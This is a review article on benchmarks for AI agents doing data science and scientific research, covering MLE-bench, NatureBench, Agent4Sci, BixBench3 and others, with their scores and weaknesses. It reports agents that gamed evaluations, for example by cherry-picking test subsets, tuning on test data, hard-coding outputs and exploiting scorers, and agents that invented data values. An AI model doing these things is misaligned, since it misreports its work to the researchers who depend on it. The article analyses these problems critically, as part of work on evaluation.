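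The hard DABStep tasks separate the models more clearly. In early 2025, o4-mini scored 14.55% on them, the best result among the models Egg and colleagues tested, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 37.0% was a large advance. Because the tasks are variants of only 23 core questions, the uncertainty around 37% could be as large as 20 points each way. Prompt wording may also affect scores. Egg and colleagues found that some reasoning models scored near zero with their standard prompt and did better with another, which might help explain why GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5.

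Nie and colleagues sampled 50 failed DSBio runs from each of four models and identified one main cause for each failure. Between 85% and 96% of the failures came from misunderstanding a biological concept, the structure of the data or a specialised tool. On QRData and DAEval, most failures came from statistics or planning. In one DSBio run, GPT-5.1 had to compare the activity of three genes in two types of breast cell. It used columns that list subtypes instead of the column with the main cell type, and named the wrong gene.

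Some of the failures that Nie and colleagues attribute to biology may be due to the wording of the question. In one task, the agent has to score genes in goblet cells, which produce mucus in the gut, using a formula that includes the "fold change vs others". Claude Sonnet 4 compared goblet cells from one part of the gut with all other kinds of cell, while the reference compares them with goblet cells from other parts of the gut. The task doesn't define "others", so a biologist might have read it either way.

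### Larger datasets and a real desktop

Two benchmarks from summer 2026 require agents to do more than return a short answer. AgenticDataBench, from Sun and colleagues, has 344 tasks in 15 fields, averaging 493 megabytes of data and 114 lines of solution code per task. The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group supplied 102 tasks from its own business. Sun and colleagues generated the other 242 with language models and then revised them by hand.

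The tasks were chosen and generated to cover 433 data-science skills, such as handling missing values, that were extracted from 6,510 StackOverflow solutions. A task needs about 24 of these skills on average. The list can only include skills that programmers discuss on that site.

In one of the Ant Group tasks, the agent must compute monthly statistics for each user from a table of loan records, and the grader compares the whole output table with the reference. A model can't produce that table by guessing, and the company's records are less likely than a textbook dataset to be in its training data. The other tasks are less protected against answers from memory, because many of their datasets come from Kaggle and other public sites.

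*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) instead has agents complete 275 tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop with a code editor, notebooks and a web browser. The agent sees screenshots, moves the mouse and types, and can take at most 15 actions. In one task, it must combine the battery power, talk time and weight of mobile phones into a new measure, draw a bar chart of the averages for several groups of phones, and name the group with the highest average. A script then checks the saved files, and in about 10% of tasks a language model also judges a figure.

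The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 56.7% of the tasks when given screenshots and a text description of the screen, and 50.6% with screenshots alone. GPT-5 completed 29.8%, and the open-source agents completed at most 1%. Three people with relevant training averaged 85.1%. The comparison was published in August 2026 and doesn't include the leading models of late 2026.

These scores measure control of a desktop as well as data analysis. GPT-4o answered 92.3% of the cleaned DAEval questions when it could run code directly, but completed only 24.5% of the tasks here. Rahman and colleagues inspected failed runs and found that the open-source agents failed almost entirely because their actions didn't fit what was on the screen, while stronger models also made mistakes in their code and reasoning. Raising the limit from 15 actions to 50 increased the success rate only from 24.5% to 25.8%.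 That test appears to have used GPT-4o, since the starting figure matches its score, and GPT-4o fails mainly at controlling the desktop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might make better use of the extra actions.

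## Prediction contests: MLE-bench, DSPredict and NatureBench

Models could answer many QRData and DiscoveryBench questions without the data files. Doing without the data is much harder in a prediction contest, where the agent has to train a model and submit predictions for every case in a test set that often has thousands. The grader needs no reference program, and any method that predicts well can win.

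A raw score means little by itself, because 0.85 may be excellent on one dataset and poor on another. MLE-bench and DSPredict therefore compare the agent with human contestants. NatureBench and the newer Agent4Sci compare it with the best published result.

### Medals in 75 Kaggle contests

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) contains 75 past Kaggle contests, selected from 586 that the team screened by hand for relevance to current machine-learning work. The team estimates that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours for 22 of the contests, in two to ten hours for 38, and in more than ten hours for 15, not counting the time to train models.

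The agent gets the contest's description and data, a computer with one GPU, and 24 hours. Kaggle often keeps the true test values secret, so Chan and colleagues usually held back about a tenth of the public training data as a new test set. The grader calculates where the agent's score would have ranked among the human teams and awards a medal by Kaggle's rules.

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
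|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |

The main figure is the share of contests in which the agent wins any medal. It doesn't measure how narrowly the agent won or missed one. In a contest to find cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0. According to *MLE-World* (2026), a score of 0.99996 there beats 87.7% of the human teams but wins no medal. Medals also make agents look somewhat better than they are, because many of the human contestants competed years ago with older tools.

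In 2024 the best agent was o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle contests. It won medals in 16.9% of contests on a single attempt and 34.1% when the best of eight attempts counted. GPT-4o scored 8.7% in AIDE, and 4.4% and 0.8% in two general-purpose scaffolds.

### Overfitting to a visible score

Kaggle usually divides a contest's test set into a public and a private part. Contestants can often submit up to five times a day and see their score on the public part, but the final ranking depends on the private part. Chan and colleagues found that some submissions had overfitted to the public leaderboard, so they used the private leaderboard for comparison.

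Picking the best of many submissions by public score is enough to cause a drop on the private part. Suppose the public part has 1,000 cases and a contestant submits 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each public score is about 1.3 points. If the models' errors are independent, the best public score will be about 83%, and the same model will score about 80% on the private part. Real submissions resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller.

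Using the scores to build the next submission can do more damage. In a contest with yes-or-no answers, a contestant could submit 100 sets of random guesses, reverse every set that scored below 50%, and take the majority answer for each case. With 1,000 public cases, this method would get about 60% of them right, but it would get only 50% of the private cases right because the contestant has learned only about the public answers.

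MLE-bench avoids this by giving the agent no test score. The agent can use a server to check a submission's format as many times as it likes, but to compare its models it must hold out some of its own training data. It can overfit to the held-out data too, but this will show in its score on the hidden test set.

### The best results in late 2026

In early 2026, Disarray, an agent that combines Claude, GPT and Gemini models, led the leaderboard on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page with 77.8%. The page marks the entry for known leakage of test answers. OpenAI paused new submissions in April. In May, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), a request to list another agent, described Disarray as "disqualified for test-set feedback" and moved to a separate table.

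In October, *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported 78.2%, the highest score without that problem. Its system, HMA, has two agents built on different companies' models take turns on the same files. Each agent runs at most five experiments before handing over. The next one starts with a fresh context, so it sees the work but not the reasoning behind it. Across six pairings, taking turns raised the medal rate by an average of 6.4 points over the agents working alone.

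A month later, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 76.0% for an agent that keeps a list of what might be limiting its score and tests one suspected cause at a time.

| Agent | Model | Date | Time per contest | Medal rate, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | October 2024 | 24 hours | 16.9% |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | September 2025 | 12 hours | 35.1% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | 24 hours | 56.4% |
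| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 12 hours | 61.3% |
| HMA | Two agents from different companies | October 2026 | 6 hours | 78.2% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| Pro² Agent | The same | November 2026 | 48 hours | 76.0% |

The Pro² Agent figures come from one run each, and the HMA figure is consistent with an average of three runs. With 75 contests, a score of 76% has a 95% interval of nearly 10 points each way, so the scores don't reliably rank the top two agents. The rise from 17% is far too large to be noise, although the agents also differ in hardware and running time.

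A few of those medals may be too easy to win. OpenAI lists four contests whose files reveal the answers. One asks which requests for a free pizza succeeded, and the data include a field for the username of the person who gave the pizza. Any model trained on that field will find the pattern, even if the agent doesn't intend to cheat. The four contests can add up to 5.3 percentage points to the medal rate. OpenAI has put off fixing them until a second version so that existing entries remain comparable.

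Specialised scaffolds matter less than they did. Li and colleagues tested two DeepSeek models on 16 of the contests, using DeepSeek's own general scaffold and ScienceFlow, a scaffold for machine-learning work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash won medals in 16.7% of runs with the general scaffold and 25.0% with ScienceFlow. The next version, V4.1-Flash, won medals in 77.1% with the general scaffold and 68.8% with ScienceFlow. Sixteen contests are too few to show which scaffold is better, but the newer model clearly did better with both.

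### DSPredict and the first result that runs

DSPredict, the prediction part of DSGym, has 38 easy contests and 54 hard ones. Nie and colleagues collected contests that had closed since 2017, several of them in 2024 and 2025. They preferred recent contests, which are less likely to have leaked into training data and better reflect current methods. They also required that Kaggle still accept submissions, so they could get official scores on the original test sets instead of making new test sets.

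Chan and colleagues looked for contamination on MLE-bench and found little. GPT-4o did no better on contests whose web pages and discussions it seemed to know, and disguising the contests' descriptions barely changed its medal rate (from 8.5% to 8.4%). The researchers did not claim that this would hold for later models. Using recent contests also gives only temporary protection, because a model from late 2026 could easily have trained on discussions of a contest from 2024.

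The January 2026 results for the hard contests appear to come from one attempt at each contest. Most of the percentages fit a total of 42 contests better than 54, so the scores may leave out some contests.

| Model | Valid submission | Better than the median team | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 85.7% | 14.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.2% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
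| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 69.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 52.4% | 2.4% | 0% |

Nie and colleagues blame a "simplicity bias". When an agent meets a technical obstacle, such as a library it can't install or a training run that exceeds the time limit, it falls back on a crude method, like predicting the median for every case in a task that calls for an image-analysis model. Once that method produces a valid file, the agent submits it and stops, whereas an experienced data scientist would treat it as a first draft.

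Chan and colleagues saw the same behavior in 2024. Agents in the two general scaffolds sometimes quit within minutes although they had 24 hours, whereas AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score. This suggests that DSGym's simple scaffold is a major reason for the near-zero medal rates. On the 22 easiest MLE-bench contests, GPT-5 won medals in 9.1% with that scaffold and 68.2% with R&D-Agent, which ran for 12 hours per contest. The reasoning settings may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The persistent agents of late 2026 may do better on the hard contests, but nobody seems to have published DSPredict scores for them.

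### NatureBench and the published record

*NatureBench* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human leaderboard with the best result in a scientific paper. The selection started with about 5,500 items published in ten Nature-family journals between 2022 and 2025, including about 2,500 research articles. Language-model agents screened them, with people confirming the critical corrections, and kept the roughly 200 papers that claimed a record on a machine-learning task, used public data of at most 50 gigabytes, and had a measure that a program could compute.

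Wang, Cheng and colleagues had about 160 tasks left after obtaining the data and building the tasks. They then had models attempt them, in some runs with access to the original paper, to expose faults. That left 90 tasks. In the final test, the agent gets the data and a description but not the paper or its method. It has four hours, usually one GPU, and no web search.

The tasks use 81 different main measures, so the benchmark converts each result into a relative gap:

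g = d × (m − m*) / |m*|

Here m is the agent's score, m* is the published score, and d is +1 if higher scores are better and −1 if lower ones are. If a task has several datasets, g is the average over them. An agent matches the published result if g is at least 0 and clearly beats it if g is above 0.1. For example, if the published accuracy is 0.80, an agent that scores 0.84 has g = 0.05 and matches it. To clearly beat it, the agent would need to score above 0.88.

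The formula gives odd results near the limits of a measure. If the published accuracy is 0.95, a clear win would need an accuracy above 1.045, which is impossible. If the published error is 0.01 and the agent's is 0.05, g is −4, far worse than the −1 for submitting nothing valid. Claude Opus 4.7 has a median gap of −0.007 but a mean of −4.54, because a few such tasks pull the mean down. Wang, Cheng and colleagues sensibly rank agents by the shares of tasks instead.

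| Agent, one run per task | Matched the published result | Clearly beat it | Invalid submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | 17.8% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.4% | 14.4% | 13 |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.1% | 15.6% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 15.6% | 4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (lowest of 12) | 13.3% | 1.1% | 5 |

The last column counts runs that produced a score but broke the rules, for example by making up outputs, recovering the answers from the files or exploiting the scorer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the runs and ruled out 34 of 1,080 across the 12 agents, none of them by the two Claude Opus models. A second judge from another company would make that comparison more convincing.

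The agent can also submit as often as it likes and see its exact score on the test data each time, and the effect of this is harder to filter out. The setup is like Kaggle's public leaderboard with no private leaderboard to decide the final ranking. Wang, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the risk of gaming, and report that almost all frequent submission on the most exposed tasks was legitimate iteration. But legitimate iteration also overfits to the test data. Many of Claude Opus 4.7's results are close to the published score, so a small upward bias could turn several near misses into matches.

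Some tasks may also be infeasible within the test's limits. Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were given the papers and tried to reproduce the published methods. Opus came within 5% of the published score on 30 tasks and DeepSeek on 21, including 16 where both did. Neither came that close on the other 55. Wang, Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability and computing budget, not to faults in the tasks. If the budget is the obstacle, a failure on those tasks is weak evidence about the quality of the agent's ideas.

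Newer models may do somewhat better. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3 beat the published result on up to 27.1% of 40 NatureBench tasks, with an interval of 20% to 35%. This figure can't be compared directly with the 17.8%, because it is based on the agent's best result, selected by true score, and covers fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks.

### Agent4Sci and the average gain

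Agent4Sci, the benchmark set in *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives the agent more to start from by providing the paper, the code and the best published model. The agent has 12 hours and eight powerful GPUs to improve the score. The set covers 20 scientific machine-learning benchmarks, from forecasting carbon in ecosystems to designing RNA.

In a pilot with the original code, agents cheated on 5 of 12 tasks by reporting only favourable parts of the test set, using test data to choose models, changing the measure, or writing the desired outputs directly into the program. Zhong and colleagues then rebuilt the tasks so that the agent sees only training and validation data. A second agent scores the final model on the hidden test set, and a third checks for cheating. The third agent found no cheating in the main runs, and a re-audit of half of the runs by models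 from other companies gave the same result.

The average relative gain over the reproduced baseline was 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4% for GPT-5.4 in Codex.

More than half of Opus's total gain came from two benchmarks. It gained 64.4% on PFDelta, which concerns power flow in electricity grids, and 46.4% on Mars-Bench, which uses images of Mars. Its average gain on the other 18 was 5.4%, and its median across all 20 was 5.6%. It did slightly worse than the baseline on two of the 20. Codex had no such outliers, and its median gain of about 3.8% was close to its mean.

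Zhong and colleagues stress that at least one of the four agents improved on every benchmark, but this could happen by chance. If each agent were independently as likely to land above the baseline as below it, all 20 benchmarks would have at least one agent above the baseline about 27% of the time. The large gains are clearly real, but the best gain on ProteinGym, a protein benchmark, was only 1.1%, and run-to-run variation could account for that.

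Most of the improvements came from routine engineering, such as tuning learning rates or enlarging the network. On Mars-Bench, Opus replaced one standard object detector with another, and the score for finding volcanic cones rose from 16.5 to 30.4. On PFDelta, it added a version of the grading metric to the training loss.

### Better predictions and scientific understanding

A higher score on a properly hidden test set shows that a model has captured a pattern that holds in new data of the same kind. That can be valuable in itself. Someone mapping Mars would want the better cone detector, and predicting protein structures was a scientific goal long before AI systems became good at it.

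But as in DS-1000 and ScienceAgentBench, other people had already made the main choices, which in these contests are the target, the data and the scoring metric. Chan and colleagues point out that working these out is part of the problem in real research. NatureBench is narrower still, because it leaves out laboratory experiments, pure theory and papers that use machine learning only as a tool. Three journals on computing and methods supply 78 of its 90 tasks. Matching the published result on 47.8% of the 90 tasks is therefore much less than matching half of what Nature journals publish.

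A higher score on NatureBench than the paper's may not mean a better method. Some of the original methods had several aims, but NatureBench grades only one measure per dataset, so an agent can beat the published number by optimising that measure alone while doing worse on the other aims.

A model can also win without explaining anything. Wang, Cheng and colleagues examined 900 runs by ten agents and found that 45.5% of the successes came from recasting the scientific problem as ordinary prediction from labelled examples, while only 8.3% came from an alternative method based on reasoning about the subject.

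Agents can use more of the science when prompted to. Zhong and colleagues gave Opus written advice to read the literature, try bolder ideas and check every hour whether it was only adjusting settings. Its average gain rose to 20.1%, and its gain on PFDelta rose to 91.0%. On PFDelta, Opus found that the grading measure follows from Kirchhoff's circuit laws, so it could train a model on the physics without labelled answers. It then used the model's predictions as a starting point for solving the power-flow equations. But Codex, given an adapted version of the advice, ended up 12.8% below the PFDelta baseline.

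## BixBench3 and Terminal-Bench-Science: whole papers and researchers' own workflows

BixBench3 tests whether an agent can carry out the analysis for a whole study, starting from raw measurements and working through a chain of steps that each depend on earlier ones. Its predecessor, BixBench, had much shorter questions. In the prediction contests, someone else had prepared the data, and the agent returned predictions for a target it was given.

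### BixBench, CompBioBench and MatTools

*Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the first BixBench, which tests agents on bioinformatics. The agent gets biological data and a question with a short answer, such as a number that must fall within an accepted range. In Phylo's tests, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 39.5%. By June 2026, LLM Stats' *BixBench*, a collection of scores, listed GPT-5.5 at 80.5%. The two results probably come from different scaffolds and perhaps different versions of the questions, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

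The evidence of saturation is stronger for two similar sets made by people. In October 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues reported in *AutoSciBench* that Claude Opus 5 scored 94.0% on CompBioBench, a set of 100 computational biology problems, and 97.7% on MatTools, which tests whether a model can use materials-science software. Most of the figures below are consistent with averages of three attempts. The "generated" columns are for harder tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote.

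| Model | CompBioBench | Generated biology tasks | MatTools | Generated materials tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.0% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.0% | 72.7% | 97.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.7% | 66.9% | 96.3% | 85.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.0% | 26.7% | 93.7% | 21.3% |

Even a small model now scores about as well as the best ones on MatTools. CompBioBench still separates small models from the best ones, but the top scores are already close to the maximum.

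A model creates each of the harder tasks by writing a question, finding or building the data, and computing the answer. It then attempts the task several times, a judge looks for ways it avoided the intended reasoning, and the model revises the task. This cycle runs for up to ten rounds. In one task, the agent counts molecules by the short barcodes attached to them. The first version had error-free barcodes, so the agent only had to count the distinct ones. The revision added sequencing errors, which make one barcode look like several, and the agent got the count wrong in all three attempts.

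Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and also rated their quality, so some of the lower scores might reflect wrong answer keys. The extra difficulty may not last long, because GPT-6 Astra already scored 96.0% on the biology tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote.

### A BixBench3 task, from raw reads to 14 tables

Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) made the tasks in *BixBench3* harder by making them much longer. They work at Edison Scientific, a company that builds AI agents for research, and three of them had also worked on the first BixBench. Each of the 20 tasks comes from one biology paper. The agent gets the paper's raw data (67 gigabytes on average and up to 241), a research objective and instructions on method. It then has 24 hours on a machine with 32 processors to produce between 4 and 14 files, which Koch and colleagues call artifacts. The full benchmark requires 138 of them.

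One task is to find out how losing the gene *tcer-1* changes messenger RNA and small RNAs in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Messenger RNA shows how active each gene is, and some small RNAs can silence genes. The data come from normal worms and two strains with different *tcer-1* mutations, with three samples of each. Each sample has a separate set of sequencing reads for each type of RNA.

The agent first trims low-quality ends from the messenger-RNA reads, matches the reads to the worm genome and counts them for each gene. It then uses the statistics package DESeq2 to compare each mutant strain with normal worms. The small RNAs go through a separate pipeline. From each analysis, the agent has to list what rose or fell at least twofold in both mutants, with an adjusted p-value below 0.05. It then combines the two analyses to find genes whose small RNAs fell while their messenger RNA rose, and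 genes that changed the opposite way. The first pattern would be expected if the small RNAs had been silencing those genes.

This produces 14 tables. The instructions specify the programs, several exact version numbers, the cut-offs and the column headings. The agent still has to install the software, keep 18 sets of reads in order, and notice when a step has gone wrong.

### How close a reproduction has to be

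The grader compares each file with the corresponding file from the paper. For a table of gene activity, it calculates one F1 score for the genes in the rows and another for the samples in the columns. It compares the numbers using Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2·r·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the agent's values and the published ones, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their means. If each of the agent's values were double the published value, r would be 1, but the CCC would be at most 0.8.

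The grader multiplies each file's scores, and the file passes if the product is at least 0.80. Suppose the paper and the agent each list 50 genes and 41 match, which gives an F1 score of 0.82. If the agent's numbers for those genes have a CCC of 0.97, the product is just under 0.80 and the file fails. A model's score on a task is the share of files that pass, and its overall score is the average over the 20 tasks.

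Koch and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.80 after experts had rated 25 files made by the model GLM 5.2. The files that the experts considered good enough to support the paper's main interpretation had an average score of 0.80. Unless those files all scored exactly 0.80, some must have scored below it, so the pass mark probably fails some work that an expert would accept.

### Scores near 50%

In August 2026, Koch and colleagues ran 13 models once on each task. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48.0%. Three newer models have since passed 50% on Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) leaderboard, which listed 20 models at the end of November. The table shows 12 of them.

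| Model | Added | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 52.3% | $59.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (with fallback) | September 2026 | 51.5% | $65.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 50.2% | $42.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 49.2% | $44.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 48.0% | $33.88 |
| Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 47.0% | $15.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 46.0% | $52.52 |
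| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 40.6% | $41.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | 36.9% | $1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | August 2026 | 24.8% | $129.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2026 | 15.3% | $88.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | August 2026 | 0.0% | $0.35 |

The ten best models score within about six points of one another. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of its average over 20 tasks is nearly 7 points, so the order of these models means little. The differences in cost are more reliable. Kimi K3 came within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol at less than half the cost, and the most expensive model got only a quarter of the files right.

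The 13 original models scored much lower on the largest datasets. They averaged 37% on tasks with less than 50 gigabytes of data, 34% on tasks with 50 to 100, and 10% on tasks with more. Limited storage may explain some of this drop, since a large dataset and its intermediate files could fill the 500 gigabytes of writable space.

The effect of long chains is less clear. Files made directly from the raw data passed 30% of the time, files one step further on passed 44%, and files beyond that passed 24%. Koch and colleagues suggest that early mistakes accumulate, which would explain the 24% but not why the middle group passed most often. The files at each step come from different tasks, and that may matter as much as the length of the chain.

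### Broken set-ups, early exits and invented data

GPT-5.5 reviewed every run and labelled the failures using a fixed list of ten types. In the lowest-scoring quarter of runs, agents stopped early about twice as often as in all runs, and were 2.2 times as likely to get stuck repeating a failed command. These low-scoring runs also had more software that the agent never got working, more missing samples, and more files with made-up or placeholder values instead of results. Of the 65 best runs, one stopped early and none got stuck.

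Made-up values are the most worrying of these failures for anyone using an agent's output, because a table of invented numbers can look like a finished analysis. The benchmark's grader catches them by comparing the table with the published one.

The labels are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-5.5 had each run's grades when it labelled the run. Models with more failure labels had much lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.92), but this may be partly because GPT-5.5 labelled more faults in runs with failing grades.

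Some failures had little to do with biology. In a task on plant immunity, Claude Opus 5 wrote column headings such as `Col-0` where the instructions required `col0_gene_id` and `col0_tpm`, so the grader treated the columns as missing. Similar mistakes spoiled two other tasks. Without those three, Opus 5 would have scored 45.5%, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 45.8%. A colleague could have fixed the headings in a minute, but a program later in a real pipeline would also have failed on them.

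### Seventy workflows from researchers

Terminal-Bench-Science covers more scientific fields than BixBench3. Researchers at Stanford University lead the project with the team behind Terminal-Bench. Scientists propose tasks from research workflows. Version 0.1, released in August 2026, has 19 tasks from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, 9 from engineering and 8 from the Earth sciences.

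In one task, the agent classifies 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, using satellite images and an expert's written protocol. In another, it proves a mathematical inequality in the proof checker Lean. A cosmology task concerns the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The agent has to diagnose what is wrong with a model of simulated or disguised spectra, then extend the model to remove the resulting bias.

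According to Terminal-Bench's announcement, only 70 of 920 proposed tasks made it into the release. Reviewers approved 464 proposals, and contributors built 386 of them. Specialists in the field checked whether each task was valid and realistic, and technical reviewers checked how it was built and graded. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark, adds on its *Terminal-Bench-Science* page that the checks include running a known solution and an agent that tries to cheat. Task-specific tests grade the agent's output in a separate environment, so the agent can't tamper with the grader while working.

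In August, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the highest success rate, 30.0% over three attempts at each task. GPT-5.6 Sol followed with 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 with 21.4%. By late October, Snorkel AI's page listed GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3%. These scores are also consistent with three attempts per task.

The page gives an error of 3.2 points for GPT-6 Astra, which is the standard error if the three attempts at each of the 70 tasks are treated as 210 independent attempts. If all three attempts at a task always had the same result, the standard error would be 5.6 points. Either way, the lead over Opus 5.5 could be chance, but the rise since August is real.

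It is harder to judge how much better the new models are at scientific work. Reviewers had picked tasks that were difficult for the best models of the summer, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An equally able model with different strengths would probably have done better on them, so some of the gain could come from this selection. Scores also depend on the test set-up. The software company Vellum quotes Anthropic's own result for Claude Fable 5.1 as 52.6%, while the leaderboard lists 40.0%.

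The best BixBench3 score rose only from 48.0% to 52.3% over the same period. One possible reason is that every Terminal-Bench-Science task has a solution that passes, whereas a BixBench3 reference is the file published with the paper. If the methods section left out a step, or the published file contains an error, agents may be unable to match it by following the instructions. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but they don't report having people attempt the tasks, which would show how many of the 138 files can be reproduced.

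### Repairing the software that scientists use

Research also depends on shared software, where one mistake can affect many studies. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 119 repairs and additions to such software, taken from 98 GitHub projects. The projects average about 80,600 lines of code, and the reference solutions add an average of 118 lines and delete 45.

One task concerns bedtools, a program that finds overlaps between stretches of a genome. An RNA read can match the genome in two separate blocks, in which case it is called a split read. Suppose each block of a 100-letter read overlaps a region of interest by 30 letters, and the user wants reads that overlap the region by at least half their length. The program should add the two overlaps to get 60 letters and keep the read. If it tested each block separately, neither would reach 50 letters and it would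 drop the read. Spotting this mistake requires understanding split reads as well as programming.

The agent can run some tests while it works, but a repair counts only if it also passes every hidden test. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt success rate in August 2026, at 47.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 42.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 40.3%, both close enough to Opus 5 that the order could be due to chance. The eight models tested did not include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5.

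Opus 5 averaged 96.6% on the visible tests and 75.1% on the hidden tests, which means that many repairs worked on the examples the agent could see and failed on others. Xu and colleagues contrast the 96.6% with the 47.9%, which overstates the gap because 96.6% is an average over tests and 47.9% is the share of tasks with no failures.

Xu and colleagues also removed the scientific background, such as equations and expected properties, from 91 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 tasks with the background and 15 without it, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 29 with it and 33 without it. The researchers suggest that an explanation can help a model or fix its attention on the wrong cause. That is plausible, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Sol solved eight tasks only with the background and twelve only without it, and a split that uneven would often occur by chance.

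### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent may be able to find the answer to a task based on a published paper. The worm task names the gene and both mutant strains, so one web search would probably lead to the paper, and its supplementary files may well contain the tables the agent has to produce. An agent that downloaded them could pass without analysing anything. This kind of contamination can occur even if the model never saw the paper in training.

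The simplest defence is to turn off web access, as Nie and colleagues did for DSGym, but BixBench3 would be unworkable without it because the agent has to install specialised software. Koch and colleagues instead route all web traffic through a gateway that allows standard software sources. To reach any other address, the agent must give a reason, and a language model decides whether to allow it. The model is meant to approve reference genomes and software manuals, and refuse papers, their supplements and processed results.

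This is a sensible compromise, but the language model can make mistakes. It allows code from GitHub, for example, and would have to recognise when a repository belongs to the paper and contains its results. The gateway also can't stop the model being tested from drawing on its training data. Sixteen of the 20 papers date from 2025 or 2026, which helps only if the model's training data end before the papers were published. Edison Scientific requires contact details to download the tasks, which should keep the tasks out of most automatic web scrapes, but the papers themselves are public.

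In SWE-bench Science, the obvious place for an agent to find the answer is the project's history, because a later version contains the repair. Xu and colleagues remove the history, links to the original repository and later change notes, and they keep the hidden tests outside the agent's workspace. An agent with web access could still find many of the repairs on GitHub.

Terminal-Bench-Science relies on its cheating trials and separate grading environment to keep agents from gaming the tasks. Its announcement doesn't mention limits on web access. Contributors develop the tasks and the code that checks the answers in a public repository. An agent with open web access could look for that code, and future models could train on it. The team plans regular releases with new tasks, which would limit both problems.

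### Known answers and new findings

All of these benchmarks need a known answer, which scientists don't have when they are trying to discover something new. In the worm task, the grader fails an agent if its gene list shares only half its genes with the published list. A scientist working on a mutant that nobody had studied would have no published list to check against, and might have to repeat the analysis by another method or run a new experiment to find out whether the agent's list was right.

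As in the earlier benchmarks, the agent works on a question someone else has chosen. The Terminal-Bench team wants scientists to keep choosing the questions, forming hypotheses and interpreting results.

One way to test whether an agent can make discoveries is to see if it reaches a finding that other researchers have made but not yet published. Koch and colleagues report that Kosmos, an AI system for research that Edison is building, made seven discoveries. Three of them matched findings that were unpublished or available only as preprints, which gives them some independent support. The other four need new evidence.

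## Tests of open research: choosing experiments, finding laws and writing follow-up papers

An open research question has no published result for an agent to match, so the agent's work must be graded against some other standard. LabBench uses the decision a laboratory made, Unsatz uses the behaviour of a simulated world, and Into the Unknown uses conditions a scientist set in advance. All three appeared between September and November 2026, so their scores come from models close to the current best.

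### What the laboratory did next

Reilly and colleagues took LabBench's 20 decisions from real records in drug discovery and genomics. (FutureHouse's *LAB-Bench* is an older, separate test of language models for biology research.) The record in each task ends just before the laboratory chose its next step. The agent has to interpret the evidence and commit to a next step without being told which records matter.

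Five agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, Grok 4.7 met 29.6%, Muse Spark 1.3 met 28.2% and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18.4%. The top two are tied, since each score has a 95% interval of about seven or eight points either way. However, Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task, while Opus took 35.

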